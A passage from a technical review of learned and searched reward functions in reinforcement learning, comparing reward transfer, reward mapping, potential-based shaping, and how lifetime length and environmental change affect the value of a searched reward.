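A designer with many earlier lifetimes to learn from can pass on something other than a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that pass on a policy. *MAML* searches for a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new task. *RL²* trains a recurrent network to choose actions. On a new task, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts by using its memory of the lifetime so far.

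RL² did better than the learned reward, which did better than MAML. Both policy methods, RL² and MAML, performed well from the beginning of a life because their agents had already learned how to move around the grid. An agent with the learned reward began by moving at random and needed time to learn from the rewards, but it eventually performed about as well as RL².

This is expected. Zheng and colleagues point out that their method amounts to a special case of RL² in which stored knowledge can affect actions only through an ordinary learning rule. In familiar conditions, that extra step mainly causes delay.

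The extra step is useful when the agent changes. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward they had trained for Random ABC still helped agents learn when their controls were reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down. The reward depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there, so a new agent only had to learn which of its own actions led to the right places. The policies from RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls because they specified the actions themselves. The reward also helped agents that had four additional, diagonal moves, and agents that learned by Q-learning, although it had been trained with a different learning method. RL² and MAML offer no obvious way to reuse a policy in these cases.

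Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing *what* to do and knowing *how* to do it. The distinction is sound, but the test with reversed controls put the policy methods at a disadvantage. RL² might well have adapted if some of the agents in its training had had reversed controls. The reward's advantage is that the designer did not need to foresee the change. If the kind of agent and the kind of world will always stay the same, these results favour transferring the policy rather than the reward.

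### One rule instead of one reward

Sometimes the environments differ so much that no single reward is a good compromise. If the designer can tell them apart, it may be better to use one rule that chooses a reward for each environment. Guo, Singh and Lewis tried this with agents that faced a long series of tasks in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*.

Their first world was a three-by-three maze with a shelter that kept breaking down and food that moved from one corridor to another. The tasks differed in how much a meal was worth and how much a broken shelter cost. The agent knew these numbers and the rules of the maze, but it planned only two steps ahead. To help it, Guo and colleagues added a term to the task reward:

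θ (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of steps since the agent was last at its current location. A positive θ encourages the agent to go where it has not been recently, and a negative θ encourages it to stay put.

An exhaustive search for the best θ in each task gave values from −1.00 to 0.90. When food was valuable and a broken shelter did little harm, the agent needed encouragement to explore. It did better with a penalty for leaving the shelter when food was less valuable and a broken shelter was more harmful. Any single θ would have pushed the agent in the wrong direction in many of the tasks.

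Guo and colleagues compared four agents over 100 series of 200 tasks. The first used the task reward alone. The second began each task with the task reward and adjusted θ during the task. The third also adjusted θ, but started each task with the final θ from the previous one. The fourth, the *reward-mapping* agent, recorded which θ had worked for which kind of task and used this record to estimate a good starting θ for the next task.

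The reward-mapping agent did best and the agent with only the task reward did worst at all three average task lengths (50, 200 and 500 steps). Starting each task with the last task's θ was better than starting afresh when tasks averaged 50 steps, but worse when they averaged 500. In a long task, an agent has time to find a good θ from scratch, whereas if it starts with a θ from an unlike task, it first has to undo it. The reward-mapping agent's lead over the agent that started afresh also shrank as tasks got longer.

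The extra computation did not explain the result. Guo and colleagues varied how deeply the agents planned and how many possible futures they simulated, and measured the time each decision took. For any given amount of time per decision, the best agent used reward mapping, and using the same time for more planning improved performance less.

The second experiment, on routing packets through a computer network, also tested a method that keeps a library of old policies and picks one to start from. Reward mapping did best whether the goals changed between tasks, the traffic changed, or both did. The policy library came second when only the goals changed, which is the case it was designed for. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the gap between them doesn't come only from what each carried over from earlier tasks.

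The routing experiment comes close to the leak described above. The added reward had a separate term for each combination of a packet's destination and the next link it could take, and Guo and colleagues note that such terms can represent any policy. The reward could therefore have held a complete set of routing instructions. They also tried learning a policy directly from the same terms and found it far slower than learning a reward for a planner to use. So the planner contributed something, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the final behaviour came from the planning and how much from the reward.

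### How different can the environments be?

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) tested learned rewards on a simulated robot arm instead of a grid, using an easier and a harder test. In the easier test, the arm did one kind of job, such as closing a door, and only the positions varied. The reward network trained on 50 versions of the job and was tested on 50 others. In the harder test, it trained on ten kinds of job, including opening a window and placing a ball in a basket, and was tested on five new kinds, such as pulling a lever.

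Each new agent had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. The reward network received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded, but during its own training it had been scored with the detailed, hand-designed rewards that come with these tasks.

In all three jobs in Pappalardo and colleagues' milder test, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents with the detailed reward. Agents rewarded only for success made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well on new versions of the jobs as on the versions used to train it. On new kinds of job, agents with the learned reward still did better than a random policy, but they succeeded considerably less often than on familiar kinds.

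Training took so much computation that Pappalardo and colleagues ran it only three times for the learned reward and five for the competing methods, so small differences mean little. As in the grid worlds, the competing methods had no experience from earlier lifetimes.

Methods that adapt behaviour directly, rather than through a reward, can also struggle with new kinds of job. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, MetaBFM. On six single jobs from the same collection, MetaBFM performed almost perfectly when only hidden details such as positions varied. It also did well on a set of 45 training jobs, but failed on the five new ones.

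A simpler reward may carry over more easily to other tasks. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) built rewards from four general events, such as picking something up or opening a door. The reward selected on two grid tasks also improved learning on a third task that the search had not used.

### Learning the whole update rule

Designers can also go beyond the reward and learn the *update rule*, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy. Reward is only one input to this procedure. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) presented such a rule, Learned Policy Gradient, which was trained on toy problems and was competitive with human-designed algorithms on a much harder benchmark.

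Research on these rules has examined the choice of training environments more closely than research on rewards has. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that Learned Policy Gradient still lost performance in unfamiliar environments. They had a program generate grid worlds where the current rule performed far below the best possible level, and trained on those. The resulting rule did significantly better than Learned Policy Gradient on Atari video games, although it too had trained only on grid worlds. The choice of training environments can therefore matter as much as their number.

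A more recent rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it matches or surpasses human-designed rules on three collections of games. People had to design the games used to discover it. *GREMLIN* (2026) explores whether random neural networks could instead supply an unlimited number of environments. Its experiment so far covers one rule and sixteen environments, and leaves open whether longer training would make the rule competitive.

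There is little direct evidence on whether a learned reward or a learned update rule makes better use of the same environments. Pappalardo and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained a second network to replace a later step in the update, the *advantage*, which estimates how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. A reward also affects the estimates for earlier actions, whereas the advantage is set separately for each action. The learned advantage did slightly better than the learned reward, but the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training jobs in the harder test. Both performed much worse on new kinds of job.

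In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of learning parts of an algorithm, none of them a reward. One part limited how far the policy could move in each update. A language model proposed formulas for this part, starting from a standard human-designed one. These formulas performed clearly worse than a trained neural network in the training environments, but the best of all the methods in new ones. Goldie and colleagues attributed this to how little the proposed formulas differed from the standard one. If rewards behave the same way, a small correction to the task reward, such as the thirst penalty, should transfer to unfamiliar environments better than a reward from a large network, though none of these experiments compares the two directly.

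## Why would a short lifetime favour a searched reward?

Because fitness includes what an agent earns while still learning, an agent that slowly learns the best policy can have lower fitness than one that quickly learns a mediocre policy. When lives are short, a search over reward functions therefore favours ones that agents can learn from quickly.

Scoring a reward over the whole lifetime can favour exploration as well as haste. Zheng and colleagues trained their reward network in two ways, scoring it by the task reward an agent collected either over its lifetime or in a single episode. The lifetime score gave better results in Random ABC and Key-Box, where trying object A can lower the score for that episode but improve later ones. A shorter lifetime leaves fewer later episodes in which to benefit from trying A.

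### Food at the end of a corridor

Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, and the only food is 20 steps away at the other end. After each meal it goes straight back to the start. The task reward is 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise, so before the first meal the agent has no reason to prefer either direction and wanders at random. On average, a random walk takes about 20² = 400 steps to reach the food. Assume the agent learns the way from one meal, so every later meal takes only 20 steps.

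In a life of 1,000 steps, this agent eats once at step 400 and then 600/20 = 30 more times, for a total of 31. An agent with guidance from the start eats 1,000/20 = 50 times. In a life of 100,000 steps, the totals are about 4,981 and 5,000. The unguided agent is 19 meals behind in both cases because it has to search for the food only once. Those 19 meals are 38% of the guided agent's total in the short life and 0.4% in the long one.

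The example is simplified. The 400 steps are an average, and about 6% of unguided agents would still have found nothing after 1,000 steps. Few agents learn a whole route from one success. In Q-learning, the value of the food spreads back one square per meal, so after the first meal the agent still wanders until it reaches the last square before the food, after the second until it reaches the square before that, and so on. If the unguided agent acts at random only when its table entries are equal, its first 20 meals take about 3,060 steps, whereas the guided agent needs 400.

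| Agent | Meals in 1,000 steps | Meals in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guided from the outset | 50 | 5,000 |
| Learns the way from one meal | 31 | 4,981 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 4,867 |

A corridor is also an easy place to search. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model of learning from rare rewards, in which learning time can grow exponentially with the distance between the learner's starting point and the rewarded behaviour. Finally, the example does not count the effort someone first had to spend finding out where the food was in order to provide the guidance.

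### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that the agent in the corridor needs hints, not a new goal. *Potential-based shaping* provides hints of this kind. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the task reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, the potential could be x/20 for a square x steps from the start. Ignoring discounting, each step towards the food then adds 0.05 to the reward, each step back subtracts 0.05, and the jump back to the start after a meal subtracts 1. A Q-learning agent needs to try each direction at most once in each square to learn which is better, so its first trip takes about 40 steps instead of 400.

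The penalties matter as much as the bonuses. Sorg describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a small bonus for travelling towards its destination but no penalty for travelling away from it, so it rode in circles. If the rewards are instead based on changes in a potential function, the bonuses and penalties of any round trip cancel, apart from discounting.

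Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of everything the shaping adds is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

This sum *telescopes*: the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, all that remains is

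γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. (In a task with episodes, the designer gives the final state a potential of zero.) The return from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same unless the designer knows more about the environment.

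For Q-learning, the added reward isn't even necessary. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that does not, but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose that both have the same experience. If Q is the first agent's table, its error at each step, which the learning rate then scales, is

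r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's entries are Q(s, a) + Φ(s), so its error is

r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same quantity, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Almost all agents of this kind choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, so the two agents behave identically throughout their lives. Wiewiora concludes that when the states fit in a table, a designer should simply set the starting values.

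The simplest potential is a constant c, which adds −(1 − γ)c to every reward. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 on every step has the same effect as starting all entries at 1. This is the optimistic start that helped the animal on the grid explore when its task reward was negative on hungry steps. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal when starting values are too low, but polynomial time with optimistic values in a deterministic world.

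Shaping does less for *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping has no effect on these methods' average update and can make individual updates noisier. The shaping rewards again telescope, so from any state s the later ones sum to −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes. On average, they therefore don't favour one action over another. Gupta and colleagues instead search for a way to blend the task reward with a designer's hints. Their search favours rewards that quickly show whether an action was good, because these still lead to good behaviour when the agent discounts the future heavily.

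The sceptic is right about the Q-learning agent in the corridor, though, because shaping would remove nearly all of the delay without changing the goal. The example therefore shows only that a short-lived agent benefits from guidance. A successful search doesn't prove that the goal had to change either, because the search can be over shaping potentials. Sorg cites work by Elfwing and colleagues that selected potentials with a genetic algorithm.

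### When a different goal is better

Changing the goal can help when the agent doesn't have time to learn the best policy, but can learn a simpler one that is nearly as good. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an agent should give up on finding the best option. In their simplest case, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward that is drawn anew for each life from a normal distribution with a mean of −1.

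Suppose that this distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and that the second lever's payoff never varies within a life, so one pull reveals it. On average, that pull yields 1 less than pulling the first lever. In about 16% of lives the second lever turns out to be better, and being able to switch to it adds about 0.083 per later pull, averaged over all lives. Trying the second lever is therefore worthwhile only if at least 13 pulls remain afterwards. If the payoffs vary from pull to pull, the agent needs several trials to judge the lever, and a longer life to make up for the reward lost on them.

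Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks to find rewards in a small maze, and varied the length of their lifetimes. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11. Networks trained for short lifetimes always walked to the smallest reward. With longer lifetimes, they learned to look for the medium reward, and with still longer ones, the largest. The more their lifetime in a test differed from the one in training, the worse they did.

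These networks learned policies from the task reward itself, and they also received a signal for how much time had passed. A short lifetime therefore doesn't by itself justify a different reward, because a learner that can account for its remaining time may settle for a less rewarding policy even when it learns from the task reward. An ordinary Q-learning agent can't account for its remaining time, because its update doesn't depend on it. The designer can compensate by choosing a reward that suits the lifetime.

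In Sorg's worms and fish example, the best reward led the agent to fish only in lives of more than 25,000 steps. An agent that ate a worm on every step of a 26,000-step life would collect a total reward of 0.04 × 26,000 = 1,040. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, so an agent that fished would have to catch 1,040 fish in the remaining 14,000 steps, or about one every 13 steps, to do as well. Potential-based shaping might have delayed the agent's attempts to fish, but fishing would have remained the optimal policy.

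An agent can also be made to settle for less without changing its reward. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) kept the reward and changed how the agent explores, so that it looks for a nearly optimal action that takes much less information to identify. In some problems with many actions, the benefit over a standard exploration method can be arbitrarily large. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) gave learned update rules, including Learned Policy Gradient, information about the agent's remaining learning time. The new rules outperformed the originals, even over training lengths that were not used to learn them. A searched reward has less to add if the learner already has information about its remaining time.

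### Does the gain shrink as lives get longer?

In the corridor, guidance gains the agent the same number of meals however long it lives, so the gain is a smaller share of the total in a longer lifetime. Sorg's experiment is the most direct test of whether searched rewards follow this pattern. Sorg repeated the search for every lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000, and compared the best searched reward with the best task reward for that lifetime. Sorg also tuned a constant added to the task reward. By Wiewiora's result, this gave the agent the best uniform starting values, so optimistic starting values alone cannot explain the searched reward's lead.

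The searched reward's lead over the task reward was small in lives of up to 25,000 steps, rose sharply at 26,000, and levelled off after 40,000 at about the value of 450 fish. The rise came when the searched reward began to penalise eating worms, so the agent carried them to the fish instead. With the task reward, fishing became worthwhile only in lives of about 40,000 steps.

The searched reward helped least in the shortest lives, when the agent had no time for anything better than eating worms. It helped much more once there was time to learn to fish, provided that the agent learned quickly. From 40,000 steps on, its lead stayed constant while the totals kept growing, so the lead shrank as a share of the total, a pattern similar to the one in the corridor. Sorg compared the searched reward only with constant potentials. A potential that rose along the route from the worms to the fish might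 have done as well, but it would have given the agent information about where the fish were. The searched rewards could not do this because they depended only on hunger.

Other evidence is less direct. The head start from Guo and colleagues' reward mapping mattered less in longer tasks, and Niekum and colleagues' evolved rewards helped more in short lives. Singh and colleagues used lives of 10,000 and 20,000 steps in a later experiment with boxes of food, but they also changed the world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lifetime.

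Agents that learn slowly from a hand-designed reward can also catch up with more training. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward gave feedback on the direction and size of each turn. The other subtracted 1 for every step and added 100 on success. Agents learned more slowly from the second version but performed equally well by the end of training.

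### A fixed training budget is a lifetime

Experimenters usually compare agents after training them for a set number of steps or episodes, called the agents' lifetime. A lead at that point may show only that agents learn faster with one reward than with the other.

Whether the budget is short depends on the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote an added reward and revised it up to three times after short trial runs. On a 5×5 map, 3,000 episodes were enough with the task reward alone. Agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with it and 99.7% with the revised reward. On an 8×8 map with the same budget, they succeeded 2.3% of the time with the task reward and 97.6% with the revised one.

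The trial runs had used extra episodes, so Wang and colleagues also gave agents extra training with the task reward alone. On the larger map, this raised their success only to 4.7%. An agent that hardly ever reaches the goal has almost nothing to learn from, so a much longer lifetime might still close the gap. But extra training beat the alternatives for a simulated one-legged robot, whose standard reward already gives feedback at every step. It led to a score of 882, while the alternatives scored at most 525.

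Wang and colleagues measured success over the last 100 episodes, not fitness over a lifetime. In the corridor, the unguided agent, which learns from one meal, will usually have found the food well before step 1,000. It then eats as often as the guided agent in the last 100 steps, so a final score would leave out the 19 meals it missed earlier. In a life of only 200 steps, about two-thirds of unguided agents would never find the food, and a final score would make them look incapable of the task. To tell a faster start from a better final policy, experimenters need to train both agents until they stop improving and report the total as well as the final score.

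Which reward does better can also depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained language models on mathematics problems. The usual reward depends only on the final answer. They designed, rather than searched for, an alternative that also credits the parts of a solution. It cuts each solution at five points, has the model continue several times from each cut, and uses the share of correct answers to estimate the chance of success there. The reward for each part is the rise or fall in that chance, much as the reward for a move can be a change in potential.

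After equal numbers of updates, the model with this extra credit led the model with the usual reward by 1.5 percentage points. But with four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all the text it generated. When both models generated the same amount of text, the one with the usual reward received 584 updates and the one with extra credit only 50. The model with extra credit ended 14.3 points behind in that comparison, and 7.8 points behind when both had equal computing time. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced these deficits to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

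## What changes when the environment changes during an agent's life?

If the environment keeps changing, an agent with a long life can lose as large a share of its meals to searching as one with a short life. In the corridor example, the unguided agent that learned the way from one meal lost 19 meals to its first search, which hardly mattered in a life of 100,000 steps. If the layout changes every 1,000 steps and the agent has to find the food again each time, it loses 19 meals a hundred times. That is 1,900 of the 5,000 meals it would get with good guidance. A real learner may do even worse, because its old estimates now lead it to the wrong place.

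An agent without limits would check for changes as often as was worthwhile. Ordinary learners don't check deliberately, and they correct old estimates slowly.

### Recurring and novel change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classifies non-stationarity by what changes, how the change unfolds (suddenly or gradually, once or repeatedly) and how easily the agent can observe it. In a search over rewards, a change affects the candidates' scores only if it happens during the lifetimes that the search scores. It is then part of the environment distribution, and rewards that help agents cope with it get higher scores.

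| Change | Example | What the search can build into the reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time in every life | Food first appears at step 10,000 | What to do before and after the change, and its timing if the reward function has a memory or a clock |
| In every life, at unpredictable times | Food moves to another corner at random moments | Incentives that help the agent notice the change and recover |
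| In none of the lives scored | Boxes that held food start to hold poison | Nothing specific to the change, though a general incentive to explore may happen to help |

### Food that appears halfway through life

Singh and colleagues studied a change at a fixed time in a six-by-six grid world with two boxes. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four smaller areas. The boxes are in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments, and stay there for the agent's whole life. The agent can try to move in four directions, open a box or eat.

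When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat it on the step after opening the box. An open box has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness and removes the agent's hunger for one step.

The candidate rewards depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of them with Q-learning agents, again tuning the learning and exploration rates for each reward.

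They ran the search under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step* condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food until after step 10,000. These were the best rewards:

| Agent | Boxes | Constant: searched | Constant: task | Step: searched | Step: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
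| Just ate | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the searched reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 more on the step when a box is half-open than on other steps. This bonus contributes nothing to fitness for the first 10,000 steps, but it leads the agent to learn the way to the boxes and keep opening them. When food appears, the agent therefore only has to discover that it should eat. With the task reward, every step in the first half of the agent's life gives −0.01, so the agent has no particular reason to learn about boxes.

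The searched reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes. On average, an open box takes ten steps to close and the walk to the other box takes fewer than ten, so agents usually do better by using both. Agents with the task reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat often enough.

The searched reward did better than the task reward in both conditions, so the change at step 10,000 can't be the only source of its advantage. Singh and colleagues plotted the results without giving the size of the gain in each condition, and lifetimes also differed between the conditions. The experiment shows that rewarding something currently useless can help the agent later, if the search has covered lifetimes in which it does. The winning reward had no information about time, so it could not encode when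 food would appear. It would probably still have helped if the food had come somewhat earlier or later.

Both of the best task rewards are slightly negative for a hungry agent. As in the Hungry-Thirsty domain, this makes the starting values optimistic, which encourages exploration. The simple task reward lacks this incentive and did much worse than the best searched reward.

### Why shaping fades

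A designer might try to encourage box-opening with potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Singh and colleagues object that the agent would unlearn the encouragement before it became useful. Suppose the designer gives half-open states a potential of c and all others zero. The agent then gains γc when it opens a box and loses c one step later, so it eventually learns that opening boxes brings no net gain.

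Equivalently, the designer could start the table's entries for half-open states at c. While there is no food, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 90% of such an entry, if we ignore *bootstrapping*, the use of later estimates to update earlier ones. After 44 updates, what remains is

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

or less than 1% of the starting value. There are four half-open states, since either box may be half-open while the other is open or closed, and each has six actions, for a total of 24 entries. If the agent opened a box every ten steps and its updates were evenly spread, half the encouragement would be gone after about 1,600 steps. Only about 1% would be left when food appeared. A bonus of 0.04 that is part of the reward itself does not fade.

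Bootstrapping matters more when all entries start equally high. Each update keeps 90% of an entry and adds 9.9% of another entry that is just as high, so the entry shrinks by only 0.1%. If all the entries fell together, each would need about 4,600 updates to drop below 1% of its starting value. General optimism can therefore last through several changes in the environment, whereas encouragement to do one particular thing fades quickly.

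### Adaptation or a memorised schedule?

A reward function with a memory can also learn when a change will come. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Non-stationary ABC, a small room with three objects. At first, A is worth 1, B −0.5 and C −1. A and C swap values every 250 episodes, so they swap three times in a 1,000-episode life. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than agents with the task reward alone or the task reward plus a bonus for visiting places they had rarely been.

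A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still the best choice, and the agent's choices became more random. The greater randomness helps because a policy-gradient learner is slow to change a nearly certain choice. In the usual form of the update, taking an action changes its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that action, so the change is ten times as large when p is 0.90 as when it is 0.99.

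An agent can prepare for a swap without losing much reward. Suppose it chooses C instead of A one time in ten during the last five episodes before the swap. Each such choice loses 2, so the expected loss is 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1. A wrong choice after the swap also loses 2, so the preparation is worthwhile if it prevents even one.

The preparation must come from a memorised schedule, because nothing in the room signals a swap in advance. The swaps came at the same times in every lifetime, and the reward network's input marked the end of each episode, so the network could learn when the swaps would happen.

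The fast recovery is harder to interpret. The network also receives the task reward, and A and C always have opposite values, so one bad visit to A is enough to infer that C is now worth 1. The network may be responding to that evidence, or it may be changing its rewards on schedule. Swapping the values at random times would help separate these explanations. The network could no longer prepare for a swap, but recovery would still be fast if it depended on the evidence. Zheng and colleagues describe the learned reward as capturing regularly repeated change, and they did not test it on a different schedule.

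*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer example of reaction to change, although it adjusted how much agents explored rather than their reward. In one world, two objects were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 100,000 steps. One kind of agent scored 1.24 with a fixed exploration setting. When a gradient method adjusted the setting, the agent scored 1.29 or 1.32, depending on the version. With recent rewards as an additional input, the scores rose to 1.58 and 1.74.

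That input covered only about the last 160 steps, so the method could not use it to count the 100,000 steps between swaps. But the method could learn to increase exploration when rewards dropped, so its advantage probably came from recognising a familiar kind of change after it had happened. With a second kind of agent, adjusting the setting helped a great deal even without the extra input.

### Habituation and comparison

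People get used to good fortune, and they compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether similar tendencies could help an agent learn. Their reward function combined three terms:

f = w₁r + w₂[r − Q(s, a)] + w₃(r − ρ)

The first term is the task reward r. The second is the difference between r and the agent's current estimate for the action, so a good outcome is worth less once the agent expects it. The third compares r with a fixed *aspiration level* ρ.

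The agents lived on a seven-by-seven grid with walls. Each step on the food square was worth 1, and an agent could stay there. Some squares held poison, worth −1, and others were hard to leave. In one version the food stayed in place for a life of 2,500 steps. In the other, agents lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to another corner every 1,250. Dubey and colleagues searched over 1,330 combinations of weights and over aspiration levels, tuned the learning and exploration rates for each reward, and averaged the results over 100 environments. These are the total task rewards for the best agent of each type:

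| Terms in the reward | Food stays | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

With the task reward alone, agents scored less in 5,000 steps with moving food than in 2,500 steps with fixed food. Dubey and colleagues explain why using a simpler world of four squares in a row. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at the food learns to value it at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the food disappears, this estimate falls very slowly, so the agent stays there. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the estimate is only 5, and each step without food brings a reward of −0.95. Adding the expectation term lowers the estimate to 1.04 and makes the first disappointment larger.

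Their update rule makes it possible to work out how long an agent would need to stay at the empty square before its estimate fell below zero, the value of actions it has never tried:

| Reward | Estimate when the food leaves | First reward afterwards | Steps until below zero, at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 100 | 0 | Never |
| Comparison | 5 | −0.95 | 52 |
| Expectation and comparison | 1.04 | −1.99 | 7 |

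### Is this a different goal?

The comparison reward is itself a task reward. It subtracts the same amount on every step, and all the lives are equally long, so it ranks them exactly as fitness does. The rise from 840 to 2,669 is therefore the difference between a simple task reward and a better one, and doesn't show that a searched reward easily beats the task reward in a changing world.

Wiewiora's result implies that the subtraction also has the same effect as higher starting values. The best comparison agent had w₃ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, so it lost 0.18 per step, which is equivalent to starting every entry at 0.18/(1 − 0.99) = 18. Wiewiora's proof applies to agents like those of Dubey and colleagues, so an agent with the matching starting values should behave identically to the comparison agent. This conflicts with their report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values.

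The expectation term accounts for the further rise from 2,669 to 2,846, or about 7%. It can be rewritten as a change in the learner's settings. Let R be the rest of the reward and M the highest entry in the next state. The update is then

Q ← Q + α[R − w₂Q + γM − Q]

which is the same as

Q ← Q + α(1 + w₂)[R/(1 + w₂) + (γ/(1 + w₂))M − Q]

This is ordinary Q-learning with a scaled reward, a higher learning rate and a lower discount factor. The best agent with both terms had w₂ = 0.1, which effectively lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.90. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor itself at 0.99 and say they did not study in detail how it interacts with the other terms. Their search found useful settings, but a designer could get the same behaviour from a task reward with a suitable constant and discount factor.

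*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026), the follow-up that searched over 312,130 reward functions, as mentioned earlier, illustrates the same problem. It used a similar grid with food that moved every 1,250 steps, and subtracted a "pain" signal from the reward. A statistical model estimated the probability of pain from whether the rest of the agent's reward was negative. Agents with the task reward averaged 1,587. Adding a "normal" pain signal raised the average to 3,102, and adding a "chronic" one raised it to 4,143.

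In the chronic model, a negative reward is equally likely with or without pain, so it provides no information about pain, and the estimated probability stays at about 0.78 throughout the agent's life. The winning reward was 0.7r − 0.9 × 0.78, which is about 0 at the food and about −0.7 everywhere else. This reward again ranks lives exactly as fitness does, and it did better than the normal signal, which responds to events. Adding an expectation term to the chronic version raised the average only to 4,215.

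### Where comparison hurts

Comparison works only with a suitable aspiration level. If the level is too high, even good outcomes fall short of it, and the agent may settle on a poor policy. If it is too low, the agent has little reason to explore. With an aspiration level of −0.1, an agent would get a positive reward on every empty square and might never find the food.

Agents with a fixed aspiration level also had trouble when food was scarce. On a 13-by-13 grid where the agent was moved to a random place after each meal, comparison alone gave an average of 103, while comparison combined with expectation gave 130. Dubey and colleagues studied a simpler version in which the agent always went back to the start after eating. Each return brought another negative reward, which lowered the start's estimated value, so the agent began to avoid the food that led there. In one case, an agent right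 beside the food had learned a three-step route to it.

In another experiment, agents repeatedly chose among ten levers. When all ten had similar average payoffs, agents with the task reward and those with a fixed aspiration level did about equally well, totalling 4,792 and 4,786. When the payoffs switched between levers once, halfway through the agents' lives, a fixed aspiration level raised the total from 4,191 to 4,561.

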